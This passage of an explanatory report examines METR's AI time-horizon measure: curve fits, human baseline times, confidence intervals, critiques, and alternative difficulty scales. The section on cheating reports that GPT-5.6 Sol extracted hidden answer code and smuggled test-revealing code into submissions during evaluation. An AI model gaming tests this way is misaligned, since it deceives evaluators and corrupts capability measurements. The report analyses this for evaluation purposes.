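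However, the exact failure rate depends on the kind of curve. METR's curve gives a strong model almost no chance of failing a trivial task, but strong models occasionally do. A few such failures flatten the whole curve, which raises the 50% horizon and lowers the 80% one. In the same note, METR refitted the curve after changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. On a curve with those two horizons, the model would fail about 12% of one-hour tasks.

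METR also fitted other kinds of curve to the real results. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. A version of METR's own curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. This is some reason to distrust differences between models' slopes, and so between their 80% horizons.

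### What the hours do not measure

Kwa describes the horizon as the amount of human labour, done in sequence by one person, that an AI system can replace with a 50% success rate. He begins his note by rejecting a common misreading, that the horizon is the length of time a system can work by itself. A model that ran for 12 hours without finishing anything would not score any higher on METR's scale. The system usually needs much less time than the person, which METR attributes mainly to its taking fewer steps, because it can often write a program in one go and has less to look up.

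A model with a 12-hour horizon can't necessarily take over every job shorter than 12 hours. Kwa points out in his note for METR that some work is worth automating only if the system succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where mistakes are serious or hard to spot. He also warns that doubling the horizon does not double the amount of work AI can take over. A better model may need help half as often, but its remaining failures will probably be more complicated and each take a person longer to fix.

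METR cannot measure a 99% horizon. Kwa estimates that doing so would take around 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, which is more than the whole suite contains. The tasks would also have to be nearly perfect. If 2% of them were broken, no model could score above 98%, and METR would estimate every model's 99% horizon as zero.

The 80% horizon is less informative than it looks because METR does not estimate it separately from the 50% horizon. It calculates both from a and b, the two parameters of the fitted curve. If a model gets better only at very long tasks, the curve flattens to fit the new successes, and the 80% horizon can fall even though the model has not become worse at any task.

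### From seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues found in 2025 that the best models' horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The earliest model they measured, OpenAI's GPT-2, had a horizon of about two seconds. Kwa says that this figure could be half a second or three seconds without much effect on the trend, since later horizons are thousands of times longer.

The original suite, now called Time Horizon 1.0, had 170 tasks. For version 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53, mostly because the old ones were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on. The number of tasks that take humans at least eight hours rose from 14 to 31. These changes made progress look faster, because the estimates for early models fell and those for recent models rose. GPT-4's horizon dropped by 35%, from 5.4 minutes to 3.5, while GPT-5's rose by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214.

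| Trend measured from | Doubling time, version 1.0 | Doubling time, version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The first row is the same for both versions partly because METR reused its old results for models from before 2023. The other rows show that the starting date matters more than the choice of suite. The four-month doubling time that Newsroom America gives for METR's earlier plot is the trend since 2023 on version 1.1, and the seven months in the 2025 paper is the trend since 2019. Horizons grow a little more than threefold in a year if they double every seven months, and eightfold if they double every four.

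On 20 November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a new suite with much longer tasks. According to Faisal, GPT-6 Astra was among the models that had reached horizons of about a working week, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months, or 110 days. At this rate, horizons grow tenfold in a year. The doubling time falls between the version 1.1 trends since 2023 and since 2024, so it confirms that the fast recent trend has continued, but it is not evidence that progress sped up again during 2026.

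The individual horizons roughly agree with this. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours, and GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours the following September. That is three doublings in ten months, or one every 3.3 months, although the two estimates come from different suites.

Doubling times are also less sensitive than horizons to errors in the human times. If every task took people half as long as METR thinks, every horizon would be half as long, but the doubling time would be the same. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied the treatment of the human times in several ways and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every case.

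### Too few long tasks

METR gives each horizon a 95% confidence interval, and the intervals have widened as models have improved. The first four rows below are version 1.1 estimates made in January 2026, before METR corrected its fitting program. The correction lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
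| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

To calculate an interval, METR repeatedly builds a new task suite by drawing at random from the original. It draws families of tasks, then tasks within each family, then attempts at each task, and may draw the same one more than once. It fits a curve to each new suite and reports the range that contains the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. The original suite has many tasks shorter than GPT-4's horizon and many longer, so the new suites all give fairly similar horizons for GPT-4.

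Few tasks lie beyond the point where the curve for Opus 4.6 crosses 50%. The model solved 14 of the 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Some random draws include hardly any of the tasks it failed, so the curve can stay above 50% far beyond the length of the longest task. The top of the interval is therefore more than five times the estimate, while the bottom is a little under half of it. Cotra does not take the 12-hour estimate literally, both for this reason and because METR more often guesses the human times for long tasks. In version 1.1, METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

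Because the suite has so few long tasks, the results also depend heavily on which kinds METR includes. About 15% of the suite is public, and developers could train on those tasks, so METR recalculated the horizons without them. Most changed by no more than 10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, to seven hours and 11 minutes. Almost all of the fall came from removing the RE-Bench tasks. On one of them, Opus 4.5 had failed every time and Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. On two others, the success rate rose from 25% to 100% and from 25% to 86%.

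Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign that Opus 4.6 had memorised them. The model generally does well on tasks that involve making something run better or faster, and most of RE-Bench consists of such tasks. The most likely explanation is therefore that the model has a real strength in this kind of work, and that a handful of tasks gave that strength a lot of weight. Seven hours and 12 hours are both fair estimates, for slightly different mixtures of work.

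METR warned on its results page in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with version 1.1. The following month, METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find out quickly what the model could not do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, and METR could not set an upper limit on its abilities without writing more hard tasks. METR responded to this shortage of hard tasks with the longer tasks in the November suite. These make it easier to tell strong models apart, though most of their human times are estimates.

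### What to do about cheating

The formula requires every run to be a pass or a failure, but some runs are hard to classify as either. In its June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model tested with its standard scaffold. METR counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test or uses a forbidden method, instead of solving the task as intended. On one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. On another, its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests its final answer would have to pass.

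METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | too long to measure reliably |

The upper bound of the second interval is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work, but the longest task in the suite used to estimate it takes less than 30 hours. The estimates differ so much because excluding the cheating runs removes all the results for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model.

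METR usually counts cheating as failure. This rule fits the purpose of the horizon best, since an employer who asked for a working program would not accept a trick that fooled the tests. It may still understate what Sol can do, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. The rule also works only when reviewers notice the cheating, since any trick they miss counts as a success and lengthens the horizon.

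Leaving out the runs in which Sol cheated would probably make it look better than it is. Sol probably cheats more often on tasks that are too hard for it, since cheating helps most there, so the excluded runs would mainly be failures. The third treatment measures something else, because stealing an answer may be equally easy whether the honest solution takes a person one hour or 100.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, citing the long-term trend in AI capabilities as well as benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR had used similar evidence, including some information from Anthropic, to judge that Mythos 5 was roughly on trend. These judgements are sensible, but they are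 not evidence that the trend has continued, because METR assumed that it had in order to reach them.

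## Whose hours are they?

The hours in METR's time horizon are mostly those of skilled contractors working on tasks they had never seen before. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) reports that most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities. Nathan Witkin, who attacks METR's method in Transformer, quotes further details from the paper on HCAST, METR's largest task collection. METR found the people who attempted its tasks mainly through its employees' professional networks. The 140 people made 563 attempts and earned $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses for success and speed.

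METR handled its other two collections differently. Its own employees did the one-step SWAA tasks, because the usual set-up adds seconds or even tens of seconds to every recorded time, which is too much for a task that takes two seconds. People attempting the RE-Bench tasks had eight hours to get the best score they could, so METR counts those tasks as eight hours long. A model passes if it matches the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Those people could use AI tools, which may have raised the pass mark.

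Of 558 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks, 286 succeeded, which leaves roughly three usable times per task. METR (2026) estimated in its March note on modelling that 80% of single attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, which for a two-hour task is between 40 minutes and six hours.

### Contractors and maintainers

A baseliner also starts with no knowledge of the surrounding project. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on real issues (requests for repairs or changes) from code that METR's own staff maintain. They timed maintainers and contractors on the issues, and ran GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 on them. Maintainers scored the results as they would review a colleague's work, from 0 for fundamentally wrong to 1 for usable as it stands. Four of the issues have times for both maintainers and contractors.

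| Issue | Maintainer | Contractor | Best model's average mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing-file error | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 0.88 |
| Change to a statistical procedure | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0 |
| One half of a two-part issue | 5 minutes | 69 minutes | 1.0 |
| Comments in ten files | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.02 |

Kwa and colleagues report that the contractors were 5 to 18 times slower than the maintainers, and the contractor's answer to the 20-minute issue still needed changes. Three of the issues took a maintainer about five minutes each, so o1, with a horizon of 39 minutes, should have solved all three most of the time. The best model nearly always solved two of them, but no model could reliably do the third, which was to add the comments. Kwa and colleagues conclude that contractors' times predict the models' results better than maintainers' times do, and that the horizon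 may correspond best to the labour of someone with little context. The contractors often didn't know the project's tools, though, whereas the models knew them but struggled with the wider context of a real codebase.

Dividing Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon by 5 to 18 to convert it into a maintainer's time would almost certainly correct too much. The result would be between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. METR designed its benchmark tasks to need little context, whereas these issues came from the middle of a working project. Newcomers also took between 64 and 93 minutes longer than maintainers on every issue, which looks more like a fixed delay than a multiple. If newcomers need about 80 minutes to find their way around, a five-minute job takes them 17 times as long as it takes a maintainer, but a job that takes them 12 hours would still take a maintainer more than ten and a half. The four issues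 were too few and too short to show which pattern holds for long tasks. METR accepts that its human times probably overestimate the time an expert would need, because people doing equivalent work in their own jobs know far more about it beforehand.

Recordings of 50 attempts show a similar overhead on the benchmark itself. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. They also spent more than a quarter of their time looking up things they had once known.

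### Which way the errors push

If METR overestimates how long a task takes people, the models that solve it look more capable than they are. Underestimating the time has the opposite effect.

Leaving out failed attempts makes the recorded times too short. If one person finishes a task in two hours and two others give up after five, METR records two hours. The bias is worst on long tasks, where often fewer than half the attempts succeed. In a reanalysis of METR's data published in November 2026, ErnestScribbler found that counting failures raises models' horizons by 28–47%. A correction of that size would be right only if people failed because the tasks were hard. But many lacked the particular expertise or stopped for no clear reason, perhaps out of boredom, and someone hired specially for the job would probably have carried on.

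Estimated times probably bias results in the opposite direction for the strongest models. Researchers estimated the human time for 21 of the 169 tasks in the 2025 paper, and most of the longest tasks in version 1.1 have estimated times too. In its March note, METR compared estimates with measured times where it had both, and found that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. These errors don't cancel among the tasks with the longest recorded times, because a task is more likely to be in that group if somebody overestimated its length. When a strong model solves these tasks, its 50% horizon comes out too long.

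To estimate how much too long the 50% horizons were, METR added extra random error to the human times, watched how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no error. This suggested cutting the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. A cruder check, which counted every task longer than eight hours as exactly eight, cut recent horizons by 10–15%. The 80% horizons are biased in the opposite direction. A long task that METR has mistaken for a short one makes a model seem unreliable at short tasks, so the 80% horizons should perhaps be about 20% longer.

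The effect of pay is harder to work out. Someone earning $75 an hour on a task that takes people two hours on average would get a $75 bonus for finishing it and another $150 for finishing it faster than everyone else. An extra hour on the task would earn them $75 in wages. Witkin concludes that most people earned more by working slowly, since only one person per task could win the speed bonus, and that the recorded times are therefore too long. But anyone with other tasks to do could have spent that hour on one of them, for the same wage and another chance at the bonuses, so they would have earned more by dropping hard tasks quickly. Kwa and colleagues say that their pay scheme encouraged people to guess or give up early. That would lower the success rate more than it would lengthen the times of those who finished.

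METR may also have given the hardest tasks to its strongest baseliners. A very able engineer might finish in eight hours a task that would take a typical baseliner 16, and METR would record it as an eight-hour task. This would understate the length of long tasks relative to short ones. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

### A human horizon of an hour and a half

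Kwa and colleagues also fitted a curve to the baseliners' successes and failures, as they would for a model. The resulting human horizon was around 90 minutes, though one would expect about eight hours, since METR was willing to pay people for up to that long per task. The same paper gives o3 a horizon of 110 minutes so, taken literally, an AI model had already overtaken experienced engineers in early 2025.

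Kwa and colleagues think the human figure is artificially low because so many people gave up for reasons connected with the pay. METR's way of assigning task lengths also lowers it. In the example where one person finished in two hours and two gave up after five, METR counts the task as two hours long because it uses only the successful attempt, but the human success rate is one in three. A few tasks like this are enough to pull the human curve below 50% at two hours, even though everyone had eight hours. A "12-hour task" is therefore one that successful people finish in about 12 hours, and most of METR's recruits might not finish it.

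This also makes a fixed 50% standard look rather arbitrary. Extended to tasks that take a working month, the human curve implies that people would finish about 7% of them, so it isn't obvious why a model should have to finish half to count as equal to a person.

### Where the curves cross

One proposed alternative is to find the task length at which the model's success curve crosses the human one. On shorter tasks the model is more reliable than METR's baseliners, and on longer tasks they are more reliable than the model. Each curve has a starting level a and a slope b, as in METR's formula, and the crossing point is where the two give the same log-odds:

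log₂(t) = (a_model − a_human) / (b_model − b_human)

With t in minutes, the human curve has a = 2.55 and b = 0.39, and GPT-5's has a = 4.1 and b = 0.58. GPT-5 does better than the humans on short tasks, but its success rate falls faster as tasks get longer, and the curves cross at about four and a half hours. GPT-5's 50% horizon on the same data was two hours and 17 minutes.

For Claude Opus 4.5 the same calculation gives 444 billion minutes, or about 845,000 years. The model's slope was 0.40, almost exactly the human value, so the denominator was close to zero and the result was very sensitive to small changes in slope. If a model's starting level is 0.8 above the human one, the curves cross at 2¹⁰ minutes (17 hours) when the slopes differ by 0.08, at 2²⁰ minutes (two years) when they differ by 0.04, and at over two million years when they differ by 0.02. No set of a few hundred tasks could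 measure slopes that accurately. For tasks that long, both curves are also close to zero, so the formula compares two negligible chances of success.

The result depends just as heavily on the people. METR's human curve gives baseliners a 22% chance of success on a 16-hour task. If better-motivated people would succeed half the time, the human curve is flatter and Claude Opus 4.5's crossing point falls to 35.9 minutes. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model, falls from 440 minutes to 39.4, which puts it slightly ahead of Claude instead of far behind, even though neither model's performance has changed. Many people want to know how long a task has to be before a person is the better choice. The crossing point can show this only if the people are trying to finish, and METR paid its baseliners in a way that often made it sensible to stop.

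### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

Suppose every recorded human time is wrong by the same factor, c. The horizons of an early model, H₁, and a later one, H₂, are then wrong by that factor too:

log₂(cH₁) = log₂(H₁) + log₂(c)

log₂(cH₂) − log₂(cH₁) = log₂(H₂) − log₂(H₁)

The left-hand side of the second line is the number of doublings between the two models, and the right-hand side no longer contains c.

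ErnestScribbler's results follow this pattern. METR treats each human time as exactly known, but the reanalysis carried the uncertainty in those times through to the final results, including that from having few attempts and from tasks nobody completed. The doubling time barely changed, and the confidence intervals for individual horizons widened by 14%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anywhere from about five to 28 hours, before counting uncertainty from the choice of tasks.

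For long-range forecasts, the growth rate matters much more than the level. In one example, Kwa and colleagues start from o1's 39-minute horizon and project when a model will reach a horizon of one working month. That date is 0.6 years later if o1's true horizon is half as long, and 4.8 years later if the doubling time is twice as long.

An error in the human times that changes with task length does not cancel out of the doubling time. Suppose METR's times are right for short tasks but five times too long for tasks near Opus 4.6's horizon. Growth from GPT-2's two seconds to Opus 4.6's 12 hours is 14.4 doublings. The error would account for 2.3 of them, so the true doubling time would be about 19% longer. Growth from GPT-4's 3.5 minutes to 12 hours is only 7.7 doublings, so removing 2.3 would make the doubling time since 2023 about 43% longer, or roughly six and a half months instead of four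 and a half. The recent trend, which attracts most of the attention, is therefore much more sensitive to such errors than the trend since 2019.

The choice of human reference may have changed one estimate of how fast AI horizons are growing. In SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real repairs to open-source software, annotators estimated how long each repair would take an engineer who had spent a few hours learning the code. Kwa and colleagues used those estimates to calculate horizons and found a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days for 2024 models on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the annotators' times for the easiest repairs were much shorter than a contractor would need. This would shorten weaker models' horizons more than stronger models', making progress look faster.

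### Witkin's case against the graph

Witkin argues in a Transformer essay that METR's graph of horizons over time can't be repaired. METR did not comment before publication, but its papers and Thomas Kwa's January note, which answers critics in general, address most of the argument.

Witkin first objects that about three baseliners per task, all found through one professional network, can't show how long tasks take "humans". In the January note for METR, Kwa agrees that top engineers, such as those at AI companies, would be faster. He treats the choice of skill level as one of several conventions that could change horizons by more than a factor of 1.25, and thinks consistency matters most. Witkin is right that "humans" is the wrong word, but a random sample of all engineers would be little better, since few employers want to know how long a database specialist would take to repair a machine-learning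 experiment. A larger group with a clearly described level of skill and experience would be more useful.

Witkin and METR largely agree about the effect of context. Witkin takes the comparison with maintainers as near-proof that METR's times are inflated, possibly by a lot, and METR also thinks they are probably too long. They differ over what follows. Witkin says the inflated hours mislead people about how much engineering work a model can replace. Kwa and colleagues say that a horizon always depends on the baseliners' skill and context. Headlines about "a week of human work" rarely include that qualification.

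Witkin also objects that METR's confidence intervals treat the human times as exact, and predicts that proper intervals for those times would be enormous. METR acknowledged the omission in March. The 14% widening that ErnestScribbler found suggests that random error in the human times adds little to the already very wide intervals. But Witkin also argues that a biased sample of people, many of whom did several tasks, breaks the assumptions behind any such interval, and ErnestScribbler's result isn't evidence against that.

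Two of the objections concern the tasks. Witkin matched 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 paper to METR's published descriptions and found that 11 had public solutions and another ten consisted of public tasks without public solutions. Models may have seen this material in training. METR later removed public tasks and found that most horizons moved by no more than 10%, which is some reassurance, but the test covered only 28 of the 157 HCAST tasks in the newer suite. Witkin also points out that no model in the 2025 paper succeeded on more than 30% of the "messier" half of the tasks, which are the most like real work, and thinks this should have been the main result. Kwa and colleagues had reported the lower scores themselves, and found that models were improving at about the same rate on both halves.

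The most serious disagreement is about the growth rate. Witkin expects that engineers with the right expertise would cut the time for long tasks much more than for short ones, which would make progress slower than METR's graph shows. Kwa replies in his note that the longest tasks in the suite are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even an error that grows with task length would not change the doubling time much. This answers the objection well for the trend since 2019 but less well for the trend since 2023. Kwa also passes on a warning from his colleague Tom Cunningham that METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025 if the estimated times for long tasks are consistently too high or too low.

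The limited evidence does not clearly support Witkin's expectation. The maintainers' advantage, as a multiple, was largest on the five-minute issues, and the recordings show that on short tasks people lost much of their time to instructions. If expertise and familiarity mostly save a fixed amount of time, they shorten short tasks by a larger proportion than long ones, and the true growth rate is faster than METR's estimate. METR could settle this by timing specialists and newcomers on the same tasks of eight hours or more.

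Witkin argued in the comments at Transformer that we should learn nothing from the graph except that AI is improving at software engineering, which nobody doubts. Witkin also dismisses similar trends on other benchmarks, because many of those rely on guessed human times too and AI companies train their models heavily for all of them. This goes too far, because even if METR had overstated the longest times by a factor of 18, the largest gap between contractors and maintainers that Kwa and colleagues give, correcting the error would remove only about four of the 14 doublings since GPT-2. Three or four of the doublings since GPT-4 would remain, with a doubling time of about ten months.

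## Is an hour the same amount of difficulty all along the scale?

METR usually plots horizons on a logarithmic axis, where the distance from 3 minutes to 30 is the same as the distance from 30 minutes to five hours. Even if METR had timed every task perfectly, these might not be equal advances. A task that takes people ten times as long is usually harder for AI, but how much harder may vary along the scale. In October 2026 Drew Nguyen and William Fithian, statisticians at Berkeley, used METR's public data to check whether it does.

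### Converting minutes into difficulty

Nguyen and Fithian took the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks of version 1.1. They inferred each task's AI difficulty mainly from which models solved it. A task that nearly every model solves is easy for AI, however long it takes a person. In their fullest version, the probability p that a model solves a task is given by

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − βθ

where α is the model's ability, θ is the task's AI difficulty, and β is the same for every model. METR's formula has the same form but puts log₂(t) where this one has θ, so it treats difficulty and the logarithm of human time as the same thing. Nguyen and Fithian keep the two apart and estimate how they are related:

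θ = f(log₂ t) + a deviation for the task's family + a deviation for the task

The function f converts human time into difficulty. It can take whatever shape best fits the results, as long as it never decreases, and it would be a straight line if METR's assumption were right. A task's difficulty can deviate from f, because one two-hour task may be much harder for AI than another. The fitting program estimates the difficulties, fits f to them, uses f to improve the estimates, and repeats until the estimates settle.

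The curve rises in a nearly straight line for tasks under 2 minutes and over 30 minutes, but is nearly flat in between. On average, a 25-minute task is barely harder for AI than a 3-minute one. Suppose each doubling of human time adds one unit of difficulty where the curve rises and a quarter of a unit where it is nearly flat. A tenfold increase in human time is 3.3 doublings, so a model would need to gain about 0.8 units of ability to go from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks, and 3.3 units to go from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks.

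Tasks within the flat stretch do differ in difficulty, but human time barely predicts which are harder. Nguyen and Fithian can't tell whether difficulty there is unpredictable or whether some other property of the tasks would predict it better.

A flexible curve always fits its own data at least as well as a straight line, so they also tested it on tasks not used to fit it. They divided the 79 task families into five groups and predicted the results for each group from a curve fitted to the other four. They scored the predictions in 12 ways, one for each combination of four error measures and three task weightings. The new method did better on all 12 scores than a version of METR's curve with one slope for every model. That version itself does better than METR's usual curve on 11 of the 12. Most of the improvement came from six models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest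 models, the old and new curves are nearly the same.

Other researchers disagree about how closely difficulty follows human time. Liu and colleagues found that a straight-line fit to the logarithm of human time explained 81% of the variation in AI difficulty on METR's original 170 tasks. Difficulty could still be flat between 2 and 30 minutes, because that stretch is only about a quarter of METR's range when counted in doublings. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (2026) found a much weaker link on 1,676 tasks with known human times. The rank correlation was about 0.42, where 1 would mean that human time and AI difficulty put the tasks in exactly the same order. Some of the difference probably comes from METR's very wide range of task lengths, since almost any task that takes a day is harder than one that takes three seconds.

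### An ability score labelled in hours

On METR's straight-line assumption, the logarithm of a model's horizon is its ability divided by the slope, α/β. If f is curved, finding the matching human time also requires running α/β backwards through f. Nguyen and Fithian left out that step and plotted the abilities directly, as 2^(u + vα) minutes, choosing the constants u and v to fit METR's published horizons as closely as possible. The resulting points were almost identical to METR's (R² = 0.996), and closer to them than the corrected horizons were.

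The two methods agree partly because a model's estimated ability depends on its results on every task, and the flat stretch affects only some of them. Both methods also use the same passes and failures, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The ability estimates still depend somewhat on human times, which help to estimate each task's difficulty. But ability isn't measured in hours, and METR's numbers come out nearly the same when the human times are left out.

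METR's graph is therefore more even than the flat stretch suggests, if read as a graph of ability. Equal climbs represent roughly equal gains in a model's log-odds of solving the tasks in this suite, including between 2 and 30 minutes. The time labels are unreliable in that range. A model plotted at ten minutes has the ability that a straight-line conversion maps to ten minutes, but its success rate may cross 50% at quite a different length. Nguyen and Fithian say that if f is curved, one should not call such a number a time horizon, though it may still be a good measure of ability.

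The label is easier to defend for models with horizons of several hours, where the curves agree. The longest task in version 1.1 takes about 30 hours, so there was no data to fit a curve to beyond that. Nguyen and Fithian warn that the curve could have another flat stretch, or a steep one, at longer task lengths, and that a check based on a straight line would miss it. METR's November suite includes tasks in that range, but until someone fits the same curve to them, nobody can tell whether going from 12 hours to 40 was a larger or smaller advance than going from four hours to 13.

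### A constant risk of failure

There is one theory on which hours would be the natural unit of difficulty. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of human work that a task contains. The success rate then falls in the same way as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

success = 2^(−t/T)

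Here t is the time a human takes and T is the model's 50% horizon, which acts as its half-life. A model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work, which is why being able to do a one-day task doesn't mean it can complete a two-day task.

If Ord's formula were right, difficulty would add up as hours do. Two one-hour jobs that both have to succeed would be exactly as hard as one two-hour job. A model whose horizon doubled would have half the failure rate per hour, so "twice as good" would have a definite meaning.

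The formula also predicts that a model's 80% horizon should be a little under a third of its 50% horizon, because success is 80% when t/T = log₂(1/0.8) ≈ 0.322. When Ord proposed the formula, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a ratio of 0.25, which he considered close enough given the noise. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both horizons for later models, using METR's data file after the March 2026 correction.

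| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 0.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 49 minutes | 0.17 |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.9 hours | 66 minutes | 0.19 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours | 70 minutes | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours | 54 minutes | 0.16 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | 17.4 hours | 3.1 hours | 0.18 |

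Every ratio is below 0.322. Kwa and colleagues had already reported that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which means ratios of 0.17 to 0.25. However, these ratios depend on the kind of curve METR fits. If the largest changes METR got from other curves all applied to one model, they would triple its ratio, which would bring even Opus 4.6 to about 0.30. Cheating could also lower the ratios. According to Metavert, METR's reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours, and any they missed would flatten the curve.

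Ord changed his mind in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton fitted a more general formula to METR's data:

success = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is Ord's original formula. When k is below 1, the risk per minute falls as the task goes on. Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every model and mostly close to 0.6. With k at 0.6, the predicted ratio is 0.322^(1/0.6), or about 0.15, which is near the middle of the table. Success also declines more gradually as tasks get longer than it does under Ord's formula. On a task four times as long as its horizon, a model would succeed 20% of the time instead of 6%. On a task a tenth as long as its horizon, it would succeed 84% of the time instead of 93%.

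For METR's human baseliners, k was about 0.37, so their success falls off even more gradually. Ord had noticed this in 2025. The baseliners succeeded half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. If their risk of failure had been constant, their success rate at 12 hours would have been below 1%, but it was still above 20%. A person and a model with the same 50% horizon are therefore not equivalent at other task lengths. The curves from Hamilton and METR fit the data about equally well, but Ord reports that their 99% horizons differ by a factor of twenty.

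### Do models get safer as they go?

A mix of easier and harder tasks could produce Hamilton's result even if models don't become more reliable as they get further into a task. Suppose the risk is constant within every task, but a model has a half-life of one hour on half the tasks and 16 hours on the other half. It will succeed on 45% of four-hour tasks and 25% of 16-hour tasks. Someone who extrapolated from the four-hour result, assuming a single rate for all tasks, would predict 4% at 16 hours, and might conclude from the higher figure that the model becomes more reliable as it works. In fact, nearly all its successes at 16 hours are on the tasks with the longer half-life.

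Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that this kind of mixture can produce any METR curve on which the 80% horizon is no more than a quarter of the 50% horizon. All the models in the table after Claude 3.7 Sonnet meet this condition. The low ratios are therefore evidence against one constant risk shared by all tasks, but each task could still have its own constant risk, or even a risk that rises as the task goes on.

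If each task has its own constant risk of failure, a model should be as likely to succeed twice on one task as once on a similar task twice as long. The length at which it has an even chance of succeeding four times out of four should then be four times shorter than its ordinary horizon. Zhao cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría in which it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter, so repeated runs agree with one another more often than they would if the risk were constant. Nguyen and Fithian also found that 83% of the sets of runs by one model on one task were all successes or all failures, whereas METR's curve with independent runs would predict about 60%.

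Zhao's estimates for five leading models in the version 1.0 data are evidence against a constant or falling risk of failure, though they depend on assumptions that the data can't verify. In version 1.1, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao gives two possible explanations for an apparent rise in risk. The risk may really rise during a task, which would make the tenth hour riskier than the first. Or human time may be only a loose guide to difficulty, in which case an hour of one task may be as hard as several hours of another. Either way, an hour wouldn't represent a fixed amount of difficulty. To decide between the explanations, researchers would have to test the same task at several lengths.

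### Straight line or exponential?

The ECI avoids human time altogether, and gives a very different picture of progress. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method behind it:

score = σ(α(C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

C is a model's capability, D is a benchmark's difficulty, and α now describes how steeply the benchmark's scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They did not use the models' release dates in the fit, but the capability of the best models still rose in a roughly straight line over time, by about 0.55 units a year.

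They then compared capability with METR's horizons and found that one predicts the other fairly well (R² = 0.85):

horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.60 | 3.8 minutes |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.09 | 23 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 2.65 | 3.0 hours |

On the capability scale, GPT-4.5 is 0.49 units above GPT-4, and GPT-5 is 0.56 units above GPT-4.5. In human time, the first gain is 19 minutes and the second is more than two and a half hours. Someone who sees only the capability graph will expect steady progress to continue, while someone who sees the time horizons on a linear axis will think progress is accelerating sharply, even though the formula converts either graph into the other.

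Epoch AI now publishes the index on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. When Epoch launched the index, it said five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's horizon, and that rule has held up well. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives Astra a score of 166, which is 16 points above GPT-5. Astra's horizon of about 40 hours is 3.5 doublings above GPT-5's, so each doubling corresponds to about 4.6 points, even though METR changed its tasks in between.

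### The case against every scale

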